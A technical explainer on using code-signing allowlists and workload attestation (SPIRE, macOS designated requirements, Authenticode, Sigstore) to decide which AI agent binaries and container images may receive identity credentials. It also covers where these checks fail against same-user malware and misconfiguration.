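# Code-signing allowlists for AI agent binaries: how they gate identity and how they fail

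## What is a code-signing allowlist, and why check it before issuing an identity?

A code-signing allowlist is a list of approved programs that identifies each program by cryptographic evidence about its bytes or its publisher, not by its file name or the user who started it. Security teams have long used such lists to control which software may run. An identity issuer, the service that gives programs their credentials, can also check the list before it lets a program act as a named AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools. The check covers the agent binary (the executable file or container image that runs the agent), not the AI model that the binary calls.

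Suppose a coding agent on a developer's laptop needs to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, so it requests a credential for the company's code repository. Malware running on the same laptop, under the same user account, requests the same credential. The issuer has to grant the agent's request and refuse the malware's.

The user ID doesn't distinguish the agent from the malware. An operating system attaches a user ID to every process (a running copy of a program), and both of these processes have the developer's ID because both started in the developer's session. Ordinary file permissions compare the user ID with the file's owner, so the malware can open any file the agent can. *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026), a design for the password-manager company 1Password, warns that other processes under the same user can also read the tokens and keys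 that a local process holds in memory.

Giving the agent its own secret, such as an API key in a configuration file, doesn't solve the problem, because the malware can copy the file and send the repository the same key. If the file is encrypted, the agent needs a second secret to decrypt it. The practice is still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organizations that run agents on shared API keys.

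Apple faced an earlier form of this problem. When Kiehtreiber (2006) presented code signing to Apple's developers in *Signed Applications*, a colleague opened the session by describing growing demand to identify a process by its application as well as by its user. Apple's parental controls had for a while relied on the name in an application's own files, and eight-year-olds got past them by renaming the game they wanted to play. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* calls such a name a claim, meaning a system's unprotected description of itself. The issuer needs evidence that the requesting process cannot simply make up.

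### Digests, signatures and credentials

The table gives the basic terms, with an invented coding agent called Tern from an invented publisher called Fernhill.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | A short fingerprint that a hash function, here SHA-256, computes from a file's bytes; changing any byte changes it | Tern 4.2 yields a string of 64 hexadecimal characters beginning 9f3c |
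| Code signature | A publisher's cryptographic signature over a program's digest | Fernhill signs Tern's digest with a private key that it keeps secret |
| Signing certificate | A document from a certificate authority that binds a publisher's name to the public key that verifies its signatures | The authority confirms who Fernhill is and certifies Fernhill's public key |
| Allowlist | A set of entries, each a rule about which programs may receive which identity | "A program with the identifier Tern and a valid Fernhill signature may be the coding agent" |
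| Workload credential | A short-lived certificate or token that names a running program | A ten-minute token naming this process as the coding agent |

Fernhill computes the digest $H(f)$ of its finished file $f$ and signs the digest with its private key to produce a signature $s$. It ships the file with the signature and its certificate. On the laptop, a verifier computes the digest $H(f')$ of the file $f'$ it finds there, then uses Fernhill's public key to test whether $s$ is a valid signature over $H(f')$. If anyone has altered the file, $H(f')$ differs from $H(f)$ and the test fails.

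That test alone does not separate Tern from the malware, because the malware's author can sign too. Apple's *Inside Code Signing Certificates* describes a two-step verification process that first checks that nothing has changed since signing, then evaluates the signer's public key. Malware properly signed by its author passes the first step, so the issuer uses the allowlist in the second to check whether the key belongs to a publisher it has decided to accept.

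A workload credential differs from an API key mainly in how the program obtains it and how long it lasts. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE calls its credential an SVID. According to *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), a program needs no stored secret to request an SVID, because SPIRE gathers facts about the caller from the operating system's kernel and compares them with its list. The credential typically expires within an hour, so a thief who steals its key can impersonate the program only until then.

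### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on a binary shows that someone with access to a particular private key signed those exact bytes. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two resulting properties data integrity (the code has not changed) and source authentication (who controlled the code when it was signed).

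What a signature shows about the signer depends on the certificate. If a developer made the certificate without a certificate authority, a verifier can be sure that two releases come from the same signer, but not who that signer is, according to Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*. A certificate authority vouches only for the publisher. The CA/Browser Forum's *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the industry rules for publicly trusted certificates, state that these certificates do not identify a particular piece of software. A certificate in Fernhill's name therefore does not distinguish Tern from Fernhill's photo editor. To tell them apart, the identity issuer needs the program's signed identifier or its digest.

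The procedure does not examine what the code does. Kiehtreiber said in 2006 that signing would not prevent bugs or protect a user who chose to trust the wrong manufacturer. Someone who agrees to run a mail program from "Hacker Inc" will get one. Malware authors can get certificates too, and the CA/Browser Forum rules provide for this. They define "Suspect Code", which covers malicious functionality and serious vulnerabilities, and classify a region as high-risk if more than 5% of the signing certificates detected there are linked to signed Suspect Code.

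A signature also doesn't cover much of what determines an AI agent's behaviour. Tern's next action depends on the model it calls, its instructions and whatever text it reads while working, and much of this can change while the binary stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools) and a workload (a running process or container). A signature check supports workload identity, which, they write, "authenticates the container and not the content". Two copies of Tern with quite different instructions would be different agents in their scheme, but both would pass the same check.

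### Who checks what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force RFC 9334) gives a standard vocabulary for arrangements of this kind. Attestation means judging evidence about what is running before anyone grants trust. The attester produces the evidence. The verifier compares it with reference values, which someone has recorded in advance as acceptable, and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by granting access.

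RFC 9334 divides an attester into two environments, one being assessed and one that collects facts about it. On the laptop, Tern is the environment being assessed, and the operating system's code-signing machinery collects the facts. Under the RFC, Tern must not be able to make that machinery collect false facts.

In Culea's design, a trusted application that the user has already installed both verifies the caller and issues its identity. On every request, it gets the caller's code-signing identity from the operating system, checks the publisher and, if the check succeeds, issues a credential that lasts ten minutes or less. The publisher's name in the credential comes from that check, so a process cannot choose its own. Culea calls the full design aspirational but reports that one product, 1Password for Claude, already checks the connecting application's signature before it releases anything,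 though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

The allowlist supplies the reference values. RFC 9334 allows checks other than equality, including membership in a set of reference values, which is roughly what an allowlist is. Each entry also states which identity a match earns. In the RFC's terms, that part belongs to the verifier's appraisal policy. The values and the policy can come from different people. Fernhill might publish the digest of each release, while the company's security team decides whether Fernhill's software should be on the list.

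The code repository is the relying party, and it receives only the credential. The evidence, Tern's signature, goes to the issuer. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office and only the passport at the border. (In Culea's full design, an authorization server sits between the issuer and the repository and combines the agent's credential with a token for the human developer.) The repository needs to trust only one issuer and doesn't have to support the signing system of every laptop. However, it can't detect a careless check, because a credential issued in error looks like any other. The issuer is also a point of failure, since an approved agent can't get a new credential when the issuer is unreachable.

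### Installing, running and holding an identity

An organization can use one list of approved software to decide what people may install, what may run, and what may hold an identity. A program may have one of these permissions without the next.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Code Signing* (2019), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, advises organizations to require valid signatures on outside vendors' software before they deploy it. Phones have the strictest controls on which software can run. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that all executable code on an iPhone must be signed with a certificate that Apple issued. Macs are less strict. Before an application's first launch, their Gatekeeper feature requires a signature that traces back to the Mac App Store or to a Developer ID, Apple's certificate for developers who distribute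 elsewhere.

The Mac's keychain, which stores passwords, is an early example of the permission that matters for agents. It decides which running programs may have a particular secret. Kiehtreiber demonstrated a keychain item whose access rule amounted to "a program with this name and this developer's signature". Other programs kept running but needed the user's approval to get the item. Apple stresses that each part of the system sets its own policy and that code signing only supplies the facts.

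In the laptop case, suppose the malware's author has obtained a genuine Developer ID. Gatekeeper's signature rule lets the program launch because it requires only that Apple has certified the developer. The identity issuer refuses the program because its entry for the coding agent specifies Fernhill as the signer. An identity list can have as few as one entry per agent, while an execution list has to admit everything people need for their work, including browsers, text editors and language interpreters. An identity list that is too strict also does less harm, because a mistaken refusal leaves an agent without access to the repository but does not stop the developer's other tools.

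Refusing malware an identity does not stop it from running or reading the developer's files. It may even read Tern's credential out of memory during the minutes the credential is valid. Culea concedes that short lifetimes limit this theft but do not prevent it. An identity also does not determine what its holder is allowed to do. Vega puts authorization outside the scope of SPIFFE and SPIRE, which establish that a caller is the coding agent. The repository must still decide whether the coding agent may delete a branch.

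### The forms in which agents ship

How much of an agent the issuer can check depends on how the agent is packaged. The simplest package is a native executable, a file of machine code that the operating system loads directly. One signature or digest can cover the agent's own program file, and the process that requests a credential runs from that file.

A desktop application on a Mac is a folder that looks like a single file. Its signature covers the main executable, the images and other resources, and a settings file that holds the program's identifier. When Kiehtreiber added one resource file to a signed demo application, the signature became invalid. Helper programs inside the folder have their own signatures, so the issuer has to know which executable will request the identity.

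Many command-line tools ship as packages of scripts, text files that an interpreter such as Python or Node.js runs. Publishers can sign scripts, but the running process is the interpreter, so a check on that process returns the interpreter's signature, not the agent's.

A container image packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, so it runs the same way on any suitable host. Cooper and colleagues list container images among the software that needs protection against tampering. For containers, it is useful to check the whole image, and facts about where it runs can supplement that check. In Vega's example, a payments service receives its identity only if its container started from an image with a particular ID, runs on a machine in a particular security group, and has the right namespace and service account in Kubernetes, the software that schedules the containers.

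## How is a program on a host machine checked and given an identity?

Suppose the developer's laptop runs Linux and the company uses SPIRE as its identity issuer. A central SPIRE server holds the allowlist entries and the keys that sign credentials. A host daemon on the laptop inspects local processes. (SPIRE's name for this daemon is the SPIRE Agent, though it has nothing to do with AI agents.)

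The daemon and the server do much of their work before Tern requests anything. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the daemon must first prove to the server which machine it is running on. A cloud machine can present an identity document from its provider. A laptop might use a private key in its security chip, or a single-use token supplied by an administrator at installation. The server then sends the daemon only the entries that apply to this machine. The daemon generates keys for the identities in those entries, gets the server to sign a certificate for each, and caches the results. It starts listening for local requests only after these steps.

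So a credential for the coding agent is already on the laptop when Tern starts, and the check decides whether Tern gets it. The server relies entirely on the daemon to inspect Tern, and anyone who takes over the daemon gets the keys for every identity on the laptop's list.

### From the socket to the digest

Tern first connects to a Unix domain socket, a file-like endpoint through which programs on one machine exchange data. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* gives the socket's default location as `/tmp/spire-agent/public/api.sock`. If Tern hasn't been configured with the location, it can read it from `SPIFFE_ENDPOINT_SOCKET`, an environment variable that SPIFFE defines for this purpose. Tern sends no password or key. The malware can connect to the same socket, but this is harmless because connecting isn't enough to get a credential.

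The daemon gets the identity of the calling process from the kernel. On Linux, the socket option `SO_PEERCRED` returns the process ID, user ID and group ID of the process at the other end. *peercred* (2025), a small software package built around this option, quotes the Linux manual as saying that these are the credentials that were in effect when the caller connected. Linux can give a process ID to a new process once the old one exits, so SPIRE's caller-tracking package, *peertracker*, includes a test for the daemon to run after its inspection to confirm that the original caller is still alive.

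The daemon passes the process ID to its workload attestors, plugins that each collect one kind of fact about a process. The one for ordinary Unix processes reads the caller's user and group. It can also find the program file through `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about every running process. For process 4127, the link is `/proc/4127/exe`. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_exe(5)* specifies that this link contains the actual pathname of the executed command and that opening it opens the executable. A process can change the name it displays in a process list, but the link ordinarily still leads to the file it started from. The attestor records the path, reads the file and computes its SHA-256 digest.

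It then writes each fact as a selector, a short piece of text such as `unix:uid:1000`. The daemon compares the selectors with its cached entries and returns the credential for the entry that matches. An X.509 credential consists of a certificate and its private key. By default, the daemon replaces the certificate halfway through its lifetime.

### One match and one refusal

SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* lists three things that an entry contains: the identity to issue, one or more selectors, and a parent ID that says which machine or group of machines the entry applies to. An administrator could create an entry for Tern 4.2 with this command (a real one would include all 64 characters of the digest):

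```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/laptop-17 \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/coding-agent \
    -selector unix:uid:1000 \
    -selector unix:path:/opt/fernhill/tern-4.2/tern \
    -selector unix:sha256:9f3c...
```

A process gets the identity only if it matches every selector in the entry. If $E$ is the set of selectors in the entry and $S(p)$ is the set that the attestor discovers for process $p$, this condition is $E \subseteq S(p)$. Extra selectors in $S(p)$, such as the developer's group, make no difference.

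| The entry requires | Tern has | The malware has |
|---|---|---|
| `unix:uid:1000` | `unix:uid:1000` | `unix:uid:1000` |
| `unix:path:/opt/fernhill/tern-4.2/tern` | the same path | `unix:path:/home/dev/.cache/helper` |
| `unix:sha256:9f3c...` | the same digest | `unix:sha256:51be...` |
| **Result** | the coding agent's credential | no credential |

The malware fails to match two selectors, though one mismatch would have been enough to reject it. If it had overwritten the file at Tern's path and started from there, its user ID and path would have matched, and only the digest would have blocked it.

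Some production entries omit the digest. HPE's *Enable Spire XName Validation Error*, a troubleshooting page for its supercomputers, includes an entry that requires only user ID 0, group ID 0 and a path under `/opt/cray`. This check is reasonable if only the root user can write to the directory, since an attacker with root access could interfere with the daemon anyway. It would be much weaker for an agent in the developer's home directory, where any program the developer runs can replace the file.

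Paths also cause practical trouble. For example, the native installer for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a launcher at `~/.local/bin/claude`, which Anthropic documents as a link to a version-specific file. Because `/proc` gives the actual pathname, an entry that names the launcher would not match. The entry has to name the version's own file, and the administrator has to change it at each update. If an upgrade deletes the file while the agent is running, Linux adds " (deleted)" to the pathname in the `/proc` link, and an exact path selector would presumably stop matching.

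The digest also changes with every release, so the administrator creates a second entry for Tern 4.3. If its digest were added to the existing entry, that entry would match nothing, because no file could match both digests. SPIRE allows several entries to name the same identity, so both versions can hold the coding agent's credential during a changeover.

### The settings that decide whether the file check happens

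By default, SPIRE does not check the program's file. *Agent plugin*, the reference page for SPIRE's Unix attestor, says the attestor supplies only user and group selectors unless an administrator turns on `discover_workload_path`. The sample configuration in SPIFFE's reference enables the attestor with an empty settings block, so anyone who copies it gets neither the file's path nor its digest.

With the default setting, the entry above would lock out Tern itself. The entry requires a path and a digest, but the attestor supplies neither, so the daemon finds no match. This failure is safe, but the obvious fix, deleting the two selectors that never match, is dangerous. It leaves an entry that requires only user ID 1000, so the malware can then collect the coding agent's credential.

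Turning on the setting requires elevated permission. Linux controls access to another process's `exe` link with the kind of check it applies to debuggers, so the daemon probably has to run as root or as the same user as the workload. On the laptop, running it as the same user would defeat the purpose because the malware also runs under that account. Culea's warning about processes reading each other's memory would then apply to the daemon and all its cached keys.

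If path discovery is on and the attestor cannot read a path, it fails the whole attestation attempt instead of falling back to the user and group. A daemon with too little permission could therefore refuse even programs whose entries require only a user ID, though this makes the misconfiguration easy to notice.

A second setting, `workload_size_limit`, controls hashing. The default, zero, allows files of any size to be hashed. A positive number sets the maximum file size, and a negative number turns hashing off even when path discovery is on, so an entry that requires a digest can never match. Without a limit, a malicious program could keep the daemon busy by making it hash very large files. A limit suited to small services might exclude a large agent binary, so whoever sets it should check the size of the agents first.

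The size limit does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can start many processes from files just under it. *Agent plugin* suggests combining it with rate limiting, which the interface did not support when that page was written. SPIFFE's configuration reference now describes an experimental rate limit, which counts requests by the caller's selectors. But SPIRE applies it after attestation, when the attestor has already computed the digest, so it protects later stages of the request and seems to do little to limit the computation spent on hashing.

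### Path and digest, but no publisher

SPIRL, a commercial issuer of SPIFFE credentials, checks Linux processes in much the same way. SPIRL's *Linux Workload Attestor* describes a component that is on by default, but with path discovery off. To read the path of another user's process, SPIRL's daemon needs `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, a kernel permission to inspect other users' processes. An administrator can grant the daemon this permission without giving it full root privileges.

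SPIRL differs in letting an administrator build the discovered facts into the identity's name or add them to a token as extra claims. The code repository in the laptop example could then receive the digest of the program that obtained the token, as well as the name "coding agent".

The two lists of properties are otherwise nearly the same. Both contain the user, the groups, the path and the SHA-256 digest. **Neither contains a publisher's signature.** An administrator can write "this exact file may be the coding agent" but not "any program that Fernhill has signed as Tern may be the coding agent". Nor does the daemon verify a signature at the time of the request. If Fernhill's name plays any part in the decision, it does so because somebody checked where the file came from before adding its digest to the list. (For containers SPIRL does offer a signature check, through SPIRL's *Docker Workload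 Attestor*.)

Teleport's *Workload Identity API & Workload Attestation* describes a third issuer, which starts from the process ID and reads `/proc`. Administrators can configure a different location for machines that keep process information elsewhere. The daemon uses this location to find the file it hashes, so the digest is unreliable if the location is. Teleport warns that a wrong value could let an attacker supply false process information and obtain credentials for unauthorized programs.

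### Bringing a signature into the Linux check

The simplest method is to verify the signature once, when creating the allowlist entry. Anthropic supports this for Claude Code with a manifest that lists the SHA-256 digest of each platform's binary. For releases from 2.1.89 onward, Anthropic signs the manifest with the signing tool GPG, so one signature covers all the listed binaries.

An administrator imports Anthropic's public key and compares its fingerprint with the one that Anthropic publishes. The administrator then downloads the manifest and its signature for the chosen release and runs `gpg --verify` on them. GPG should report a good signature from Anthropic's release-signing identity. It also prints a warning that no trusted signature certifies the key, which Anthropic says is expected for a newly imported key. The fingerprint comparison is therefore needed to connect the key to Anthropic.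 If the fingerprints match and the signature is good, the administrator can copy the Linux digest from the manifest into a `unix:sha256` selector.

From then on the daemon compares digests and never reads the manifest. It still rejects a binary that has been altered on the laptop, but an attacker who can alter the company's list doesn't need Anthropic's signature, because the daemon accepts any digest on the list. The signature also offers no protection if an automated job copies digests from the manifest without verifying it first.

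Linux distributions also verify signatures at installation. Anthropic publishes signed repositories for three package managers, which check the repository's signature automatically. This check establishes where the package came from, but it doesn't give SPIRE a selector or stop someone with sufficient access from changing the installed file later.

The kernel can enforce signatures when a program runs, using the appraisal mode of the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The publisher or administrator attaches a signature to the file in an extended attribute, which is data the filesystem stores alongside the file's contents. When a process tries to execute the file, the kernel computes the file's hash and verifies the signature with keys the administrator has loaded. If verification fails, the kernel refuses to run the file. An IMA policy can also cover the shared libraries a program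 loads, which the digest of the main executable does not cover.

Another kernel feature, fs-verity, protects a file's contents after installation. It divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in a tree until a single root hash remains. Enabling it makes the file's contents read-only. The kernel checks blocks against the tree as it reads them from disk, so it detects a change without rehashing the whole file. The resulting fs-verity digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so an administrator can't substitute one for the other in a SPIRE entry.

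Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a kernel security module, can restrict which programs run, which fs-verity doesn't do on its own. An IPE policy might allow a file to execute only if it has a valid fs-verity signature or is on a protected read-only volume.

All of this happens before Tern contacts the SPIRE daemon, and none of it appears in the Unix selectors. It still makes those selectors more reliable, because if the kernel refuses to run unsigned files, unsigned malware cannot request a credential in its own process. Signed malware might still request one if the kernel trusts its signer, so the entry needs a digest or a well-protected path to single out Tern.

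### macOS: a signature on the running program

On a Mac, the issuer can base its decision directly on the publisher, because the operating system links each running process to its code signature. The issuer starts with the audit token, a record from the kernel that identifies the process on the other end of a connection. The token includes a version number and the process ID, so a new process that reuses an old ID has a different token.

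In *trusting the team_id codesign naming scheme?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains how to get a publisher's name from an audit token. The checking program maps the token to a code object, which represents the running program, and requests the object's signing information. This includes a chain of certificates, the first of which names the signer. The engineer cautions that the process is slow and suggests caching the result.

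The developer who started the exchange had confused two values that any macOS rule depends on. A **Team ID** is a short string that Apple assigns to one development team and never reissues to another. Only authorized members of the team can ship code with it, barring what the engineer calls "security breaches". A **signing identifier** is a name the team picks for one of its programs. Many teams use a form such as `com.fernhill.tern`, but Apple doesn't require it, and another team can choose the same name.

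The developer then found a case of this on his own machine, where two programs had the signing identifier `chrome_crashpad_handler`. Google Chrome had launched one and Microsoft Teams the other, and each had its own company's Team ID. An issuer that checked only the signing identifier would have treated them as the same program. Checking only the Team ID would let Fernhill's photo editor pass as Tern.

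Apple's answer is the designated requirement, a rule that identifies a program across its versions. For software from outside Apple it typically combines the Team ID with the signing identifier. A simplified one for Tern, with an invented Team ID, looks like this:

```
anchor apple generic
and identifier "com.fernhill.tern"
and certificate leaf[subject.OU] = "FH72Q9XK4T"
```

The first line requires a certificate chain that leads back to Apple. The second requires Tern's signing identifier, and the third requires Fernhill's Team ID, which Apple places in the signing certificate. The rule contains no digest, so Tern 4.3 satisfies it as soon as Fernhill signs and ships the release, but an older version with a known flaw also satisfies it.

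An issuer that wants to identify one exact build can use its code-directory hash. The code directory is a table inside the signature that holds hashes of the executable's pages and of related items such as its settings file. The publisher signs this table, and its hash is a compact identifier for the build. This hash differs from the SHA-256 digest of the file on disk. A Mac binary that contains separate versions for Intel and Apple processors has a code directory for each, so a list of exact builds may need two values for one release.

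Macs have long given programs access to stored secrets on this basis, as in Kiehtreiber's keychain demonstration. An updated program normally satisfies the same requirement, so the user doesn't have to approve it again. Newer keychain items can belong to an access group that several programs from one team share. The group's name normally begins with the Team ID, and each program's signature must authorize its membership, which keeps other publishers' software out.

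XPC, Apple's system for messages between local programs, allows a similar check on a live connection. A service can set a code requirement for its callers, and macOS then rejects messages from any program that doesn't meet it. An identity issuer would do much the same, setting Tern's requirement on the connection and issuing a ten-minute token to any program that meets it. Culea describes 1Password for Claude as working in a similar way.

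### Windows: Authenticode and App Control

Windows programs use a signature format called Authenticode. The publisher usually embeds the signature and its certificates in the executable, but Windows also accepts a separate signed catalog of file hashes. A timestamp from an independent service lets the signature remain valid after the certificate expires, because it shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid.

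Embedding a signature changes the file, so Authenticode leaves the signature and a few related fields out of its hash. The Authenticode hash of `tern.exe` therefore differs from the SHA-256 digest that an ordinary hashing tool reports, and if an administrator copies the wrong one into a rule, the rule will never match.

App Control for Business is the Windows feature that uses these signatures to decide which software may run. An administrator can allow a program by its hash, path or publisher. A publisher rule can also specify the original file name and a minimum version, for example "signed by Fernhill, originally named `tern.exe`, version 4.2 or later". Both details are stored inside the file and covered by the signature, so renaming another Fernhill program to `tern.exe` does not satisfy the rule. Such a rule identifies a program much as the Team ID and signing identifier do on a Mac,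 but it can also require a minimum version.

App Control only restricts which programs may run, so the issuer still needs its own check. On Windows, SPIRE's daemon listens on a named pipe instead of a Unix socket. A daemon that checked signatures could get the caller's process ID from the pipe, find the executable, verify its Authenticode signature and compare the signer with the list. This would verify the file on disk, whereas the Mac procedure starts from the running program. Windows's standard data-protection interface also has no close equivalent of the keychain's per-program rules. It ties an encrypted secret to a user account, so any program running as that user can normally have Windows decrypt it.

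The Unix selectors don't include a Team ID or an Authenticode signer, so a company that wants to combine these checks with SPIRE needs another way to supply that information. One option is a custom attestor plugin that verifies the signature and returns the publisher as a new selector. Another is the Delegated Identity API described in SPIFFE's reference, which lets an authorized local program inspect other processes itself and submit selectors for them. The daemon accepts those selectors without further checks, so the program can impersonate any workload whose credentials it can obtain. It therefore needs as much protection as the daemon.

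### How Claude Code and Codex are signed

Whether a publisher rule is possible depends on what the publisher ships. The table compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Platform | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Signature from "Anthropic PBC"; notarized | Signed binaries; signed and notarized disk image |
| Windows | Signature from "Anthropic, PBC" | Unclear; check the downloaded file |
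| Linux | No signature on the binary itself; signed manifest of digests | Sigstore signature added to the release process |

Anthropic documents Claude Code's signatures and how to check them, with `codesign --verify` on macOS and `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` on Windows. The publisher's name has a comma on Windows but not on macOS, so a rule that compares names as text needs both spellings. This is a good reason to use the Team ID on a Mac. Installing Claude Code through npm, the package manager for JavaScript software, delivers the same native binary. The running process is that binary, so the issuer checks it rather than the Node.js interpreter.

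Codex's development records show what OpenAI added to its release process, but current releases may not all include these steps. OpenAI's *rust release*, the script that builds the releases, signs two Mac executables, `codex` and a helper that passes requests to OpenAI's service. It stops with an error if no signing identity is available. It also turns on Apple's hardened runtime, which by default blocks several ways of inserting other code into a running program. A signature is weak evidence of what a process is running if another program can load its own code into it. OpenAI's *Commit graph*, the project's history, records the addition of a signed and notarized disk image containing both executables.

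*feat*, OpenAI's note on a code change, explains why the company chose Sigstore for Linux. Linux has no central signing authority comparable to Apple's or Microsoft's, and signing with GPG would have required OpenAI to create and look after a private key. Sigstore's "keyless" method instead gives the signer a short-lived certificate tied to an existing identity, such as that of an automated build. An administrator can verify the Sigstore signature before adding a Codex digest to the list, just as with Anthropic's manifest. SPIRE's Unix attestor reads neither the signature nor the manifest, so on Linux both agents still need an entry with the digest of the specific release.

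## How are agents shipped as container images checked?

Suppose Fernhill also ships Tern as a container image, and the company runs it on a Kubernetes cluster instead of on the developer's laptop. If the image runs Tern as Node.js scripts, SPIRE's Unix attestor would hash only the interpreter. An image digest covers the interpreter, scripts and libraries.

An image consists of layers, which are archives of files, and a configuration file that records details such as the default startup command. A manifest lists the digests of these parts, and the image digest is the digest of the manifest. Leaving out sizes and file types, for a configuration $C$ and layers $L_1, \dots, L_n$,

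$$D = H(M), \qquad M = \big(H(C),\, H(L_1),\, \dots,\, H(L_n)\big).$$

Changing one line in a script changes the digest of its layer, and therefore $M$ and $D$. An image for several processor types has an extra manifest that points to one manifest per type. One release can therefore have several valid digests, just as a Mac binary built for two processors can.

The image digest $D$ does not cover changes made when the container starts or while it runs. Kubernetes lets the person who deploys Tern replace the startup command, set environment variables and mount extra files without changing $D$. $D$ also stays the same if a process alters files inside the running container.

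### Tags and digests

People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `tern:4.2`. A tag is a label in the registry (the server that stores images), and anyone with write access to the registry can normally move it to another image. A reference by digest, such as `tern@sha256:7d1e...`, always refers to the same image. If a reference contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image.

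By default, a machine in the cluster usually skips the download if it already has an image with the requested name. If Fernhill moves `tern:4.2` to a patched image, a machine that downloaded the tag last week can keep running the old image while a new machine runs the patched one. An allowlist entry that names the tag would match both images.

SPIRE now has a selector for Docker containers that avoids this. *github spiffe/spire v1.14.0*, a copy of SPIRE's release notes, lists the addition of `docker:image_config_digest`, whose value is $H(C)$ rather than $D$. It still identifies the packed files, because the configuration contains a hash of each layer's contents. The administrator has to add an entry for every release, as with `unix:sha256`, whereas a rule about who signed the image can cover releases that Fernhill hasn't built yet.

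### How Sigstore signs an image

Suppose Fernhill builds Tern with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, and signs it with Sigstore's keyless method. Upton (2025), in *Workload Identity Meets Supply Chain Security*, describes the steps:

1. The build job gets an OpenID Connect token from GitHub. This is a signed statement that identifies the workflow (the script that defines the job), its repository and its branch.
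2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, generates a new private key and sends a certificate request to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with the token.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that binds the new key to the workflow's identity.
4. Cosign signs the image digest and throws the private key away.
5. Cosign records the signature in Rekor, a transparency log, meaning a public append-only record of signatures.
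6. Cosign uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry to the registry.

The certificate lasts only minutes, but a cluster may check the signature months later, so the verifier needs independent evidence that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* requires this evidence to be either a log entry or a timestamp from a separate service. Fernhill can also search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

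Fernhill no longer has a long-lived key to protect, but it must protect the workflow, because a compromised build can obtain a valid signature. It also depends on GitHub to identify the workflow accurately and on Fulcio to check GitHub's token.

The build job can also sign a provenance statement, which records the source code and build process that produced the image. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* lists the commit, workflow and build machine as typical contents. An attacker who can write to the registry can replace Tern's image but can't produce a provenance statement signed by Fernhill's workflow.

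### Checking the image when Tern requests a credential

When Tern connects to the host daemon's socket, the daemon first gets Tern's process ID from the kernel, as on the laptop. Linux places a container's processes in a control group whose path usually includes the container's ID. The daemon uses this ID to look up the digest of the container's image through Kubernetes or Docker, then requests signatures over that digest from the registry.

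The verifier checks that the signature matches the digest, that the certificate leads back to Fulcio, and that the log entry or timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime. Then it compares the certificate's subject and issuer with the policy. The subject is the signer, here Fernhill's release workflow. The issuer is the service that issued the signer's identity token, here GitHub, rather than Fulcio, which issued the certificate. A policy needs both values because another login service could issue a token for the same name.

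In SPIRE, the host daemon does all of this. pkg.go.dev's *sigstore* (2024), the documentation for SPIRE's verifier, describes a configured list of allowed issuers and subjects. If an image passes, the verifier returns selectors based on the image's signature and log entry, and the daemon compares them with the allowlist entries as usual. If verification fails, the verifier returns an error. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), SPIRE therefore refuses an identity to any workload running an unsigned image. Red Hat's post calls this feature experimental, but *github spiffe/spire v1.15.0* records that it is no longer experimental.

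Teleport's host component, `tbot`, finds the image digest, collects the signatures and sends them to Teleport's central Auth Service, which verifies them and evaluates the policy. An administrator can stop trusting a signer by changing one central policy, whereas SPIRE's list of allowed signers is part of each host's configuration. Teleport's signature checking requires its Enterprise licence.

Even when a central service makes the decision, the check still depends on a trustworthy host. `tbot` can't forge Fernhill's signature, but the Auth Service relies on `tbot` to report which image a process is running. Someone who controlled `tbot` could presumably report Tern's digest for a different container, and Tern's genuine signatures would then pass every test.

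SPIRL verifies signatures on the host, but unlike with SPIRE, attestation still succeeds if verification fails, and the daemon leaves out the facts about the signature. SPIRL chose this so that a brief Rekor outage wouldn't stop credentials for every workload. The policy for Tern therefore has to require the signature facts. If it checks only the namespace and service account, an unsigned image can still get the credential.

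### Teleport's example rule

Upton's demonstration gives an application access to Amazon cloud storage only if its image has provenance from GitHub Actions. The policy has three conditions:

| Condition | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub Actions' token service, exactly |
| Subject | `<organization>/<any repository>/.github/workflows/<any workflow>@refs/heads/main` |
| Attestation | A provenance statement in the SLSA format, an open standard for build records |

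In the demonstration, an attacker takes over the registry and replaces the application's image with one that steals customer data. The malicious container starts and requests a credential. `tbot` finds no provenance statement for the image's digest, so the Auth Service refuses the request, and the container can't read the storage. The audit log records the digest and the reason for the refusal.

**The rule accepts any workflow on the main branch of any repository in the organization**, so if Fernhill used it, an image of the photo editor would pass just as Tern's would. The policy also checks only that a provenance statement exists and who signed it, not which commit it describes. In Upton's example, the identity takes its name from the pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together), and whoever deploys a pod can choose its name. Someone allowed to deploy the photo editor could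 therefore name its pod `tern` and get Tern's identity.

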